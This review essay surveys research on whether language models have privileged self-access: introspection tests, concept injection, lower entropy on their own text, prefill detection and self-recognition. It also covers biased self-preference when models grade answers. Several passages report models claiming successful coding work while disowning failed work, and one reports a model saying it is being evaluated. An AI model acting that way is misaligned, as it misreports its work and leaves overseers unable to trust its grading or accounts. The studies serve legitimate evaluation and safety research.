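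Hubinger objected that training would merge a predictor's duplicate information about itself. John_Maxwell compared this to expecting a zip program to compress its own source code unusually well because it "already knows about itself". Hubinger answered that the comparison fails for networks such as GPT-2. Zip's method is fixed code, but a network learns almost everything about how it predicts, so that information counts towards its complexity. John_Maxwell replied that a network would do terribly at predicting some of its weights from the others. Hubinger accepted that it might not understand its weights, but maintained that it has its own predictive process available.

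Whether a network can use that process as a description of itself depends partly on which layers run the process. If the network represents "what this predictor will say" in its middle layers but does the relevant computation in its final ones, the middle layers can't use that computation in the same forward pass, and Hubinger's merger would save nothing. For short and simple outputs, the computation might finish early enough to reuse. Even Lukas Finnveden, who otherwise argued against the dualist view in this discussion, agreed that a predictor trained on fixed data and then frozen probably wouldn't seek out self-fulfilling forecasts.

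### Do models have privileged access to themselves?

Both the shortcut argument and Hubinger's objection would be more plausible if models had privileged access, meaning that they could use information about themselves that outsiders lack. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes the demanding standard that a model should report on its own state better than another model that sees the same prompt and text.

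Felix Binder and colleagues ran the best-known test in *Looking Inward* (2024). They asked a model, M1, about its behaviour in hypothetical situations, for example what the second character of its answer to some prompt would be. They fine-tuned M1 to answer such questions about itself, and fine-tuned a different model, M2, on the same facts about M1. If M1 had only the information in the training data, M2 should have been able to match it. The results were:

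| Model being predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

More training data didn't close the gap, since the other model's accuracy levelled off at about 35%. After a model had learned to predict itself, Binder and colleagues also changed its behaviour by further fine-tuning. Its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, even though its self-prediction training had described the old behaviour. That is fairly good evidence that the model drew on its current computation rather than only on memorised facts.

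The suggested mechanism is self-simulation, in which the model computes the answer it would give and then reads off the property in question. A single forward pass could do this for a short answer but not a long one, which fits the models' failure on several properties of longer responses. The models also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, and training in self-prediction did not clearly improve their results on a broader test of what models know about themselves. In *llms can learn about themselves by introspection*, a forum discussion of the work, a critic suggested that the hypothetical question just rephrases the original one. The researchers replied that before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 was worse than Llama 70B at predicting GPT-3.5's behavior. Being the same model therefore isn't enough to make self-prediction easy.

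However, M2 may have been a poor imitator. *Strangers to Themselves* criticises the design for this reason, since M2 learned from a limited set of examples. Song and colleagues add that two models can differ so much that one has trouble learning the other's habits, even if neither has privileged access. They therefore tested whether a model's answers to questions such as "Is this sentence grammatical?" matched its own sentence probabilities better than they matched a nearly identical model's. They found no advantage, either for grammar or for choosing the next word. In the grammar test, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model.

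Later replications also conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how they and each other would respond to changes in a prompt. Each model predicted the other's responses just as well as the other predicted its own. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, a model's explanations of its own answers helped outside models predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models did, even when those other models were stronger. This also held for Gemma 3, which produces no separate reasoning trace to draw on. But the other explainers came from different model families, so this result is also open to Song's objection about similarity.

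Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that Binder's models may have had privileged access, but they don't accept that this would be introspection in a strong sense. A model can simulate its own answer by running an ordinary computation, without representing that computation. This objection matters less for the shortcut argument, which requires only that a model reuse its computation. Models can apparently do this for short answers, but they did so reliably only after training that rewarded it.

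### Detecting injected concepts

Jack Lindsey took a more direct approach in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changing a model's internal state and asking the model about the change. To get a pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations, a technique called concept injection, while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought.

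With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. A response counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept word, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from seeing that word in its own output. Injection also didn't make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

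In another test, Lindsey prefilled Opus 4.1's reply with an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally answered no. But if Lindsey had injected the matching concept into its activations before the prefill, it tended to answer yes. The model seems to have compared the word with its earlier internal state, and such a check could help a model tell its own output from someone else's.

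It is less clear what models detect. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed a model towards a concept, with no change to its activations. Four open models often reported these as injections too, even when the instructions explained the difference. They may have detected that something was unusual without distinguishing an internal change from a strange input. Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat the test on the Claude models, whose activations aren't public.

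Injection detection also appears to depend on post-training. Lindsey found no net ability in the base models tested, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports the same for open-weight base models. The base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials with one and 42.3% of trials without one. The researchers also tested OLMo 3.1 32B at successive stages of training. Fine-tuning on example replies didn't produce the ability, which first appeared after direct preference optimization, where a model is trained to favour one reply over another. The preference data didn't need to come from any particular subject area, but training on the preferred replies alone, without the rejected ones, didn't produce the ability.

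### Why this doesn't settle what pretraining rewards

A post-trained model may succeed because of an ability it gained in pretraining or one it gained in post-training. The OLMo results give some support to both explanations. Training on only 5,000 preference pairs produced some detection, which suggests that the model already had many of the components it needed. But the researchers also traced detection to a specific circuit in the post-trained model and didn't find that circuit in the base model. Binder's evidence has a similar limitation, because the models were fine-tuned to predict themselves, and pretraining doesn't directly reward that.

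Failure in base models isn't decisive either. When someone asks a base model whether it detects an injected thought, it continues a transcript in which a character answers that question. Its 42% false alarm rate may mostly reflect how often it expects such a character to say yes. Song and colleagues tested base models without fine-tuning, but still relied on prompted answers. The training data for some of their models also ended in December 2023, when language models had written much less of the web and the reward for modelling them was smaller.

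If the shortcut argument is right, a base model will use its own computation when it continues text by a similar model, whether or not it can report doing so. Measuring the probabilities and entropies that the model produces as it reads text by different authors is therefore a better test than asking it about itself.

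## Does a model process its own text differently from other text?

Post-trained models, at least large ones, predict the next token more confidently when reading text they generated than when reading another model's text. G. and Lindsey found this in all five large models they compared. They found no such difference in base models, though their tests of base models were weaker. The effect may not involve any representation of "my text", since a model could also become more confident just because its own text rarely contains tokens it gave a low probability.

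### Measuring confidence while a model reads

A language model produces a probability distribution over the next token at every position, even when someone else wrote the text. The entropy of that distribution, H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), measures the model's confidence, not its accuracy, so a model that is confident and wrong has low entropy and a high log loss.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model, had a median entropy of 0.02 nats when reading its own chat replies and 1.74 nats when reading ordinary web text. This comparison doesn't show much, because chat replies and web pages also differ in subject, format and style.

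G. and Lindsey therefore ran a more controlled version. They asked Llama and four other post-trained models, from the Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi families, the same 20 questions, such as "How do vaccines work?" and "What causes earthquakes?" Llama then read all the replies in the Assistant's turn of a chat, in the user's turn, and as plain text with no chat markers. Its entropy was lowest on its own replies in all three formats, and the gap between its own replies and the others was largest in the Assistant's turn. Placing a reply in the Assistant's turn also lowered Llama's entropy, whichever model had written it.

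To test whether Llama's prose is just very predictable, the researchers had each of the five models read the replies of all five in the Assistant's turn. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own replies. If Llama's prose were easier to predict, the other four models would have had their lowest entropy on it too.

The effect isn't limited to the Assistant's usual voice. When all five models wrote and read as pirates, or as scientists, each still had its lowest entropy on its own text. The role also matters. In a test with Llama alone, entropy was lower when the writing role matched the reading role, and lowest when both were the default Assistant. Llama wrote all of these texts, so which network wrote a text can't be the only factor affecting entropy.

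G.'s follow-up, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, describes a related experiment in which Llama played a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, and in each role answered a question about looking at the stars. It then read the answers either with the original role prompt or with a prompt to be a helpful assistant. The first 20 or so tokens were on average two to three times as surprising with the assistant prompt as with the role prompt. The difference had shrunk by the 80th token, as we would expect if the model gradually picks up the role from the text.

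### Model size and training stage

The advantage for own text grew with model size. Models with about 2 billion parameters had essentially no advantage, and their entropy on their own text was equal to or slightly higher than on other models' text. In models with about 70 billion parameters, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on their own text. But each size class had only two or three models, and the comparison texts apparently came from the same five large models throughout. The smallest models' replies were therefore compared with those of models more than ten times their size. If large models write more predictable prose, this would hide some of a small model's advantage on its own text.

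To see when the effect appears in training, G. and Lindsey used OLMo-3 32B, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage. They compared each checkpoint's entropy on its own text with its entropy on the five large models' text:

| Checkpoint | Advantage for own text |
|---|---|
| Base model | Essentially none |
| After supervised training on example replies | Only in the Assistant's turn; reversed in the other two formats |
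| After direct preference optimization | In all three formats |
| After reinforcement learning | Wider in all three, mostly outside the Assistant's turn |

The effect's early appearance is surprising because the first two stages of post-training don't use text that the model samples as it trains. A model apparently doesn't need practice on its own output to process that output differently. The researchers suggest that training on the Assistant's turns makes the model more confident there, so its replies contain more unsurprising tokens, which make it more confident still. They don't claim that this fully explains the effect. In OLMo 3.1 32B, a close relative, the ability to detect injected concepts appeared only after preference training, so that ability seems to develop separately.

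The evidence about base models is limited because OLMo is the only one in these comparisons that was tested on text it had generated. The Llama base model also showed no special treatment of "its" text, but that text came from the post-trained Llama. Song and colleagues found that a base model and its post-trained version differ significantly in their predictions, so there is no particular reason to expect the Llama base model to process those replies as its own.

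### How surprise could change confidence

G. and Lindsey propose that a model internally represents the surprise S of each incoming token, which is the model's log loss on that token. Under this mechanism, unsurprising tokens make the model's next predictions more confident, and surprising tokens make them less confident. A model's own text should contain many unsurprising tokens, and a long run of them would lower the entropy of its predictions.

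This is because average surprise is H(q), the entropy of the text's own distribution q, plus a penalty D(q‖p) for any mismatch with the model's prediction p. On text sampled from the model's own distribution, the penalty is zero, so average surprise equals the model's entropy, H(p). On someone else's text it differs from H(p) by

H(q) − H(p) + D(q‖p).

If the other author is about as predictable as the model, the first two terms cancel, and the text is more surprising than the model's predictions implied.

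This formula also suggests another explanation for the OLMo base result. Base models tend to write more varied text than post-trained ones, and the comparison text came from post-trained models. H(q) could then be well below H(p), which would offset the mismatch term. The base model might have had some advantage on its own text that didn't show because the other models' text was more predictable. A comparison with text from a different base model would avoid this problem.

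The base version of Llama does show the link between surprise and confidence when it generates text. G. and Lindsey varied the sampling temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the software draws a token. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the distribution unchanged, entropy stayed roughly flat as the text grew longer. Entropy fell at lower temperatures, where the sampled tokens are less surprising, and rose at a high temperature.

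The researchers then measured the effect of single tokens. They took a fixed context, recorded the entropy H of the model's prediction, appended one token, and recorded the new entropy H′. They repeated this with tokens from many ranks of the same distribution, from the most likely to some much less likely ones. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β

The left side is the relative change in entropy. On the right, (S − H)/H is the token's surprise relative to what the model expected, a is the model's sensitivity to it, and β is the change in entropy after a token exactly as surprising as expected. The fitted sensitivity a was similar for the post-trained Llama at the start of a chat reply, the same model on web text, and the base model on web text. The intercept β was close to zero on web text for both models and strongly negative in chat.

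In an example with invented values, a is 0.2 for both kinds of text, and β is −0.3 in chat and 0 on web text. If H is 1 nat and the next token has a surprise of 1 nat, entropy stays at 1 on web text but falls to 0.7 in chat. If the token has a surprise of 3 nats, entropy rises to 1.4 on web text and 1.1 in chat.

The negative intercept doesn't necessarily show that the model recognises its own text. In the chat condition, the context was only the user's question, so it contained no earlier text by the model. In all three conditions, the appended token came from the model's own distribution. The intercept may instead reflect the chat format, or the fact that the first word of a reply often determines how the reply will go. Measuring the intercept mid-reply would help distinguish these explanations. The shared sensitivity a is better evidence for the proposed mechanism.

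A steering experiment tested whether the internal representation of surprise affects confidence. The researchers sorted activations into bins by the surprise of the incoming token and averaged each bin. They pushed the activations in the first half of Llama's layers towards one of these averages. Pushing towards high surprise raised the entropy of the output, and pushing towards low surprise reduced it.

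Llama also represents its own entropy, but steering with that representation moved output entropy by only 0.04 to 0.06 nats when the targets spanned 0.93 nats. The model therefore seems to represent its uncertainty without its confidence depending much on that representation. The comparison with the first experiment is imperfect because the second used fewer layers, though it also used stronger steering.

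### Does the effect require recognition?

G. and Lindsey call the entropy gap implicit recognition, but the surprise mechanism doesn't require the model to represent who wrote the text. A model with only this mechanism would become more confident on any unsurprising text, including its own text, a familiar recipe or a standard software licence.

The main experiments can't rule this out, because they compared a model's own text with other models' text without matching the two for surprise. The controlled comparisons also included no human text. G.'s follow-up added human-written summaries and famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence. Llama's entropy was very low on the famous passages, yet it almost never claimed to have written them, so low entropy alone isn't enough to make Llama claim a text as its own. The follow-up used the same Llama model and shares an author with the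 original paper, so it isn't an independent replication.

Some evidence about internal representations is harder to explain by surprise alone. The researchers kept the post-trained Llama and the chat format fixed and varied only whether Llama or Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct wrote the Assistant's turns. The activation directions that tracked entropy and surprise in one case were nearly perpendicular to those in the other. If the model only registered how surprising each token was, we would expect it to represent the same amount of surprise in much the same way whichever model wrote those turns.

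This is suggestive, but Qwen-2.5-3B is far smaller than Llama, so its replies probably differed in quality as well as authorship. The paper is also inconsistent about the wider comparison, between the base model on web text and the post-trained model on its own replies. The main text gives the similarity in shape between the two sets of representations as 0.2 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the appendix reports at least 0.79 for six of the eight quantities measured.

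A more direct test would use passages by another model that are exactly as surprising to the reading model as its own text. If the reading model were still more confident on its own text, surprise couldn't fully explain the difference in confidence. If the difference disappeared, there would be little reason to attribute it to recognition.

### Choosing a topic before the first word

A model producing its own reply might also select the content before it starts writing. G. and Lindsey tested this with eight open-ended prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 replies to each. The post-trained Llama concentrated on fewer topics than the base model for all eight. They interpret this as the model committing to a topic before its first token. However, a narrow range of answers doesn't show when the model picks one, because it could strongly favour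 pizza and still pick it only when it reaches the word that names the food.

In their next experiment, they made the choice for the model. For example, they asked it to describe haggis, took the opening words of its reply ("Haggis is"), and used them as a prefill after either the same request or an open-ended request to think of a food. In the post-trained model, entropy over the rest of the reply was higher after the open-ended request in all eight domains. One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the abstract and discussion agree with the result given here. In the base model the pattern was reversed, perhaps because the prefill narrowed down a request that had left many answers open.

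The model had written the prefilled words itself, so an unfamiliar style can't easily explain the increase in entropy. A broken plan is a reasonable explanation, but the two requests also differ in wording and may call for different kinds of reply. A useful control would prefill the open-ended request with the topic the model was most likely to choose. If a broken plan caused the increase, entropy should then stay low.

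*Where's the Plan?* (2026) suggests that models don't generally plan specific words far ahead. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict the token that the model would generate several positions later. On general text, accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, the probes were not clearly better than guessing from overall word frequencies at any layer of the three models tested. A model could still commit to a broad topic without having chosen any particular later word, so the topic results aren't evidence of a detailed plan.

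### Asking a model whether its reply was prefilled

In another experiment, G. and Lindsey told Llama that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written, or "prefilled", the beginning of its reply. Llama had to answer a question, examine its answer and then give a verdict on whether it had been prefilled. In five of the eight domains, Llama reliably detected short prefills on an unexpected topic, with probabilities of 0.56 to 0.99 for the verdict "prefilled".

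A language model stores keys and values for each token it has read, and later tokens retrieve information from them through attention. The researchers next altered these stored entries. After Llama had answered the open-ended request with a prefill about haggis, they replaced the entries for the user's request with entries from "Describe haggis". The probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell below 0.01 in four of the five domains and to 0.16 in the other. Conversely, when the model had freely chosen a different food, inserting the haggis request could make it report a prefill that had never happened. This worked in all eight domains, but only if the researchers picked a suitable moment for the swap in each.

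The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model began its analysis. This suggests that the model makes the comparison when it has to give a verdict, rather than keeping track of who wrote what along the way. The researchers also split the swap's effect into a part along the entropy and surprise representations and a remainder. The first part left the verdict unchanged, and the remainder reproduced the entire effect. So the explicit verdict appears to depend on a different mechanism from the entropy gap.

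It is less certain that the model is comparing its answer with a stored intention. After the swap, the stored request is about haggis, so an answer about pizza no longer fits it. That mismatch would be a good reason to suspect a prefill even if the model had never formed a plan. The model also detected prefills before any swap, which is better evidence for an intention because haggis is a valid answer to "Think of a food". Even then, the model might have reacted to an unlikely choice or an abrupt opening.

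The two mechanisms may also be less separate for questions about authorship in general. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, steering Llama along an entropy-related direction changed how often it claimed to have written a text.

### Prefill detection in more capable models

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested more recent models. To avoid prefills so harmful that a model would disown them on principle, they used 1,527 trivial choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way across seven phrasings. They then inserted text arguing for one of the options into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. They checked whether the model returned to its usual preference (resistance) and whether it said, when asked, that someone else had written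 part of its text (detection).

Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its preference, depending on where they were, and raised no false alarms on untampered text. It detected far more with more helpful prompts, up to 95% of the insertions into its reasoning, so the lower figures partly reflect how the researchers asked. For Claude, the inserted reasoning appeared between special tags in the visible reply, which isn't quite the same as its hidden reasoning.

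Across the models, detecting inserted text was almost unrelated to resisting it (r = 0.08). The odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32.4 times as high when the text opposed the model's usual preference as when it agreed. Claude models detected inserted reasoning much more often when a different model had rewritten it, but the rewriting made little consistent difference to whether they resisted.

Resistance therefore doesn't show that a model recognizes its own text. A model that usually picks indie games may drift back to them no matter who wrote the previous sentence. The effect of style on detection is closer to what self-recognition would require, but a model can detect that a passage is out of character without using any record of having produced it.

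In longer transcripts, where models use tools to complete tasks, it is even harder to tell what the verdicts are based on. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of transcripts in which an assistant had already done something seriously wrong, but the researchers had no transcripts in which Opus 4.5 itself had behaved that badly, so they could not measure how often it would wrongly disown its own. On ordinary coding tasks, some models were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successes. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally left in GPT-5.2's messages, and removing the tags changed its verdicts substantially.

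Wang and colleagues avoided some of these problems by giving 14 models the same set of conversations, with some assistant turns replaced. Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.80, meaning that it would rank a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. But all the models saw the same original turns, so these can't have been each model's own writing. The test therefore measures how well a model spots a turn that doesn't belong, rather than self-recognition.

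When the researchers just asked the models to continue, the models almost never mentioned the replaced turns, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by members of the same team (Africa, Souly and colleagues), also found that detection was inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous.

Developers have started to report on related questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a test of "self-recognition bias" among its honesty evaluations. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6, even though it said significantly more often than earlier models that it was being evaluated. A model is susceptible if it follows the inserted text, so Sonnet 5 could be easier to steer with prefills than Sonnet 4.6 but no worse at detecting them.

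## Can a model say which text it wrote?

Some post-trained models can pick out their own text, though usually only slightly more often than chance, and their accuracy depends on whose text they have to tell it from. G. and Lindsey found that models' predictions have lower entropy on their own text, but models may not be able to use this difference to answer a question about authorship. Even a correct answer may only show that the model recognises the kind of text it would write.

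A model usually can't remember earlier conversations, so it can't look up whether it wrote a text. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a benchmark with 600 questions on self-recognition, describes the task as inferring who wrote a text from regularities in it rather than from memory.

### Two tests and their controls

In the pairwise test, researchers show a model two responses to the same request, one of which it generated earlier, and ask which it wrote. In the individual test, they show the model a single text and ask whether the model wrote it.

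Comparing two texts gives the model more information than judging one, but also more ways to succeed without recognising its own style. If its texts are usually longer, it can pick the longer one. Many models also favour the first or the second text regardless of content, so researchers present every pair in both orders. When the model judges one text at a time, always answering "yes" gets all of its own texts right, so researchers can correct for this by giving equal weight to its own texts and texts by others. They can also check whether the model gives "yes" a higher probability on its own texts, which can reveal an ability to recognise them even in a model that always answers "no".

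Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, ran both tests on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, using summaries of news articles. In the pairwise test, GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at telling its summaries from those by people and the other two models. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored close to 50%. When the researchers swapped the order of the summaries, GPT-4 changed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%, so Llama 2 was mostly choosing by position. Only GPT-4 showed any real ability in the individual test, and it rarely identified any summary as its own, even when it had written it.

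### A direction that controls the claim

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, compared a small post-trained model with its base model. In the individual test, they measured how often a model gave "yes" a higher probability on its own text than on a human's:

| Type of text | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Base model |
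|---|---|---|
| News highlights (CNN) | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSUM) | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Responses about Wikipedia articles | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations of documents | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The post-trained model did better than chance on every type except the Wikipedia responses. In the pairwise test, it could also tell its summaries from those of other language models, but it lost most of this ability when the researchers trimmed all texts to the same length. It could still tell its text from human text.

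Length may be a legitimate cue, because a model could know that it tends to write at length. The base model also used length as a cue, but it guessed that the longer text was someone else's. Ackerman and Panickssery think the post-trained model learned during post-training what its own output looks like. That is plausible, but the base model's failure is weak evidence for it, since a base model may just be bad at answering questions about itself.

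The post-trained model apparently didn't rely on how surprising the text was to it. In the continuation task, its own text was less surprising to it than the human text in 99% of pairs. But the correlation between relative surprise and the model's choice never exceeded 0.16 in any comparison. The model would usually have done better by choosing the less surprising text.

The researchers then looked for a direction in the model's activations that separated its own text from human text, using pairs it had judged correctly. Adding this direction around layer 16 made the model claim it had written nearly every text, and subtracting it made the model deny nearly every text. Removing the direction cut the share of texts it claimed from about 50% to under 30%, whoever had written them. Adding the direction only while the model read the text could also change its answer.

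This is good evidence that the direction controls whether the model claims authorship, but weaker evidence that it tracks whether the model wrote the text. The direction activated most on cheerful, conversational texts and least on unpleasant or technical ones. With the direction added, the model also claimed to be Optimus Prime, "a humanoid robot developed by Tesla". Adding far too much of it made the model repeat "I am good" over and over. The direction seems to combine a concept of "me" with the tone that post-training encourages.

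The base model's activations also differed between its own text and human text, but this difference didn't correlate with its answers. In the post-trained model, the correlation was weak (about 0.11 to 0.14). Post-training may therefore have taught the model to use information about style that it already had when answering "did you write this?"

### Why the results conflict

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They had ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, write 1,000 texts of about 100 words and another 1,000 of about 500 words. Each model then judged whether it was the author of each text. Each had written a tenth of the texts, so answering "no" every time would have been 90% accurate. The models averaged 82.1% accuracy on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones.

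The models did worse than they would have by always answering "no", but they may still have had some ability to recognize their own texts. Suppose a model wrote 10% of the texts, and says "yes" to 50% of its own and 25% of the others. Its accuracy is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 75% = 72.5%, almost exactly the average on the long texts. If its own texts and the others counted equally, it would score 62.5%, which is better than the 50% expected by chance. Several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, almost never said "yes", so their answers reveal very little about whether they could tell the texts apart. Comparing the probabilities of "yes", as Ackerman and Panickssery did, might have shown whether they could.

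Bai and colleagues also asked the models to name the author of each text from a list of all ten models. Accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing. On the long texts, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although these had written only 40% of the texts. Only four of the ten models ever named themselves. Telling the models that the author was on the list barely helped.

This task depends on a model's information about its own name and how the other models write, as well as its ability to recognise its own style. GPT-5 sometimes reasoned that "gpt-5" couldn't be the author because it hadn't been released yet. GLM-4.5 identified itself as Claude in half of its answers to "Who are you?" The visible reasoning also linked good writing to GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini. So the test is strong evidence that models are bad at naming authors, but it could easily miss a modest ability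 to recognise their own text.

Differences in quality can distort the simpler tests too. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), Davidson and colleagues had models write "security questions" whose answers should help them recognise themselves. Several models answered without knowing the purpose, and the model being tested then had to pick out its own answer. The models tended to choose the answer that looked best. A strong model that does this will seem to recognise itself when the other models are weak, and will score below chance when they are stronger.

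St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, measured how much of the conflict this could explain. They tested 21 models on conversation, summaries, code and questions about safety, and measured each model's quality by its rating on Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. Models were much better at telling their own text from that of lower-rated models, and often did worse than chance with higher-rated ones. In the pairwise test, the texts models claimed as their own also correlated closely with the texts they preferred, with preference accounting for 61% to 89% of the variation in claims across the four kinds of text.

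The researchers then estimated how accurate each model would be against an author with the same rating, where 0.5 is chance:

| Model | Pairwise test | Individual test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Most models stayed above chance, so quality doesn't seem to fully explain the result. But the Arena rating describes a model's average quality, and a model could still be the better writer on these prompts. The researchers also didn't control for length or correctness. When they compared only texts by models with nearly the same rating, too few comparisons remained for a firm conclusion.

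Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same model because the results differ so much between columns. Gemini 2.5 Pro looks good at recognising its own text in the pairwise test and almost incapable of it in the individual test. Placing the texts in the assistant's earlier turns instead of the user's message made the individual test even harder, with an average of 0.52. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from differences in the tests and in the competing authors.

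### Does recognition cause self-preference?

Researchers often use language models to grade other models' answers. Self-preference is a grading model's tendency to favour its own text, and it is a bias if that text isn't better. Panickssery and colleagues proposed that models do this because they recognise their own text.

To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. They report that both exceeded 90% accuracy, though Llama 2's average pairwise scores stayed below 0.8 in their detailed results. Across the fine-tuned models, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition.

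However, models trained on unrelated tasks fell on the same line. GPT-3.5 trained to pick the longer CNN summary scored 0.17 for self-recognition and 0.19 for self-preference on these summaries. The researchers used these tasks to check for side effects of fine-tuning, but the result also suggests a simpler explanation. A model trained to choose between two summaries by some rule may keep using that rule when the question changes. Its two scores would then rise and fall together even if neither caused the other.

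A more convincing experiment involved no training. The researchers labelled each summary with an author and asked the models which summary they preferred. On the XSUM articles, GPT-4's preference score for its own summaries was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with the labels swapped. On the CNN articles it only fell from 0.94 to 0.89, and Llama 2's scores didn't fall on either set. So telling a model that a text is its own can sway its judgement, but this doesn't show that it would recognise the text without a label.

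St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim text by Qwen 3.0 30B as its own. When the model then judged texts, it ranked Qwen's 1.14 places higher on average. We would expect this if recognition causes preference, but the model may also have learned to select Qwen's style whenever asked to choose.

It is also unclear how much self-preference there is to explain. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a judge may score its own answers highly because they are good, and corrects for this by subtracting an independent estimate of their quality. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this correction isn't enough, because a judge that got a question wrong may also be unable to tell which answer is right, and so may vote for its own wrong answer even if it has no bias towards itself.

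They therefore compared how often a judge chose its own inferior answer over a better one with how often it chose another model's inferior answer over the same better one, and counted only the excess as self-preference. On average, this removed 89.6% of the measured effect. On news summaries like those in the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 was 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's, though this comparison used only 163 summaries. Some larger models still favoured themselves. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the excess was 19 points for Qwen2.5 72B and 23 points for Llama 3.3 70B. Self-preference therefore seems real in some models, but much weaker than the early measurements suggested.

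### Would a pirate claim the Assistant's text?

In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether it had written one-sentence news summaries. As the ordinary Assistant, it gave the answer "Me" a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 on its own summaries and near zero on human-written summaries and famous passages. On a separate set of 20 human summaries, the average was 0.16. These results look much better than the smaller Llama models' results.

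G. then had the model write summaries as 22 characters, including a librarian, a dragon and Shakespeare, and judge them as each character and as the Assistant. On average, a character claimed its own text with a probability of 0.78. The Assistant claimed the librarian's text with a probability of 0.89 but the pirate's with only 0.05, although the same network had written both. The claims also weren't symmetric. The pirate claimed the dragon's text at 0.97, while the dragon claimed the pirate's at only 0.30.

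We might expect a character to claim a text if it finds the text about as predictable as the text's author does. For the Assistant, this comparison worked well. The more uncertain the Assistant was about a character's text, relative to the character itself, the less often it claimed the text (r = −0.81). For the most distinctive characters, the comparison failed, and a better predictor was

H(Assistant reading the text) − H(character reading the text),

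where H is the model's average entropy as it reads. The larger this difference, the more often the character claimed the text.

To check whether the Assistant is special, G. replaced it in this formula with each of the 22 characters. The Assistant was among the three best references for seven of the eight most distinctive characters, but a poor reference for characters who resembled it. G. suggests that the model may be comparing two hypotheses, "my current character wrote this" and "the Assistant wrote this", but the evidence is correlational and comes from one model.

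### "I wrote this" or "I could have written this"?

The Assistant claimed summaries by Llama's base model about as readily as it claimed its own. If the question is which network produced the text, those claims are wrong, and so are its denials of the pirate's text. It also denied writing text that it had generated at very high temperatures, which tends to be garbled. All three results make sense if the model is judging whether the Assistant could plausibly have written the text. G. interprets the claims about the base model's summaries the same way.

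For a model without a record of what it wrote, this may be the best available approach. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it wrote a text are

P(text | me) / P(text | other author) × prior odds.

Suppose a model is 100 times as likely as a human to write a certain summary, and as likely as a sibling model. If the prior odds are even, the probability that the model wrote the summary is 99% when the other candidate is the human and 50% when the other candidate is the sibling. The same method can therefore work very well for telling a model's text from a human's and fail for telling it from a similar model's.

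The base model's summaries may not be such a hard case, because the two versions of Llama differ in their predictions. Ackerman and Panickssery's smaller Llama could still tell its text from its base model's after they equalised the lengths, perhaps because the base model's text was sometimes degenerate. G. used only about 30 one-sentence summaries of each kind, which leaves little room for differences in style to show.

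A stricter test would match the texts for surprise, a control that the entropy experiments also lacked. Style and quality would then not help, and a model without a record of its earlier output should score 50%.

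## Do base models infer that a language model wrote their context?

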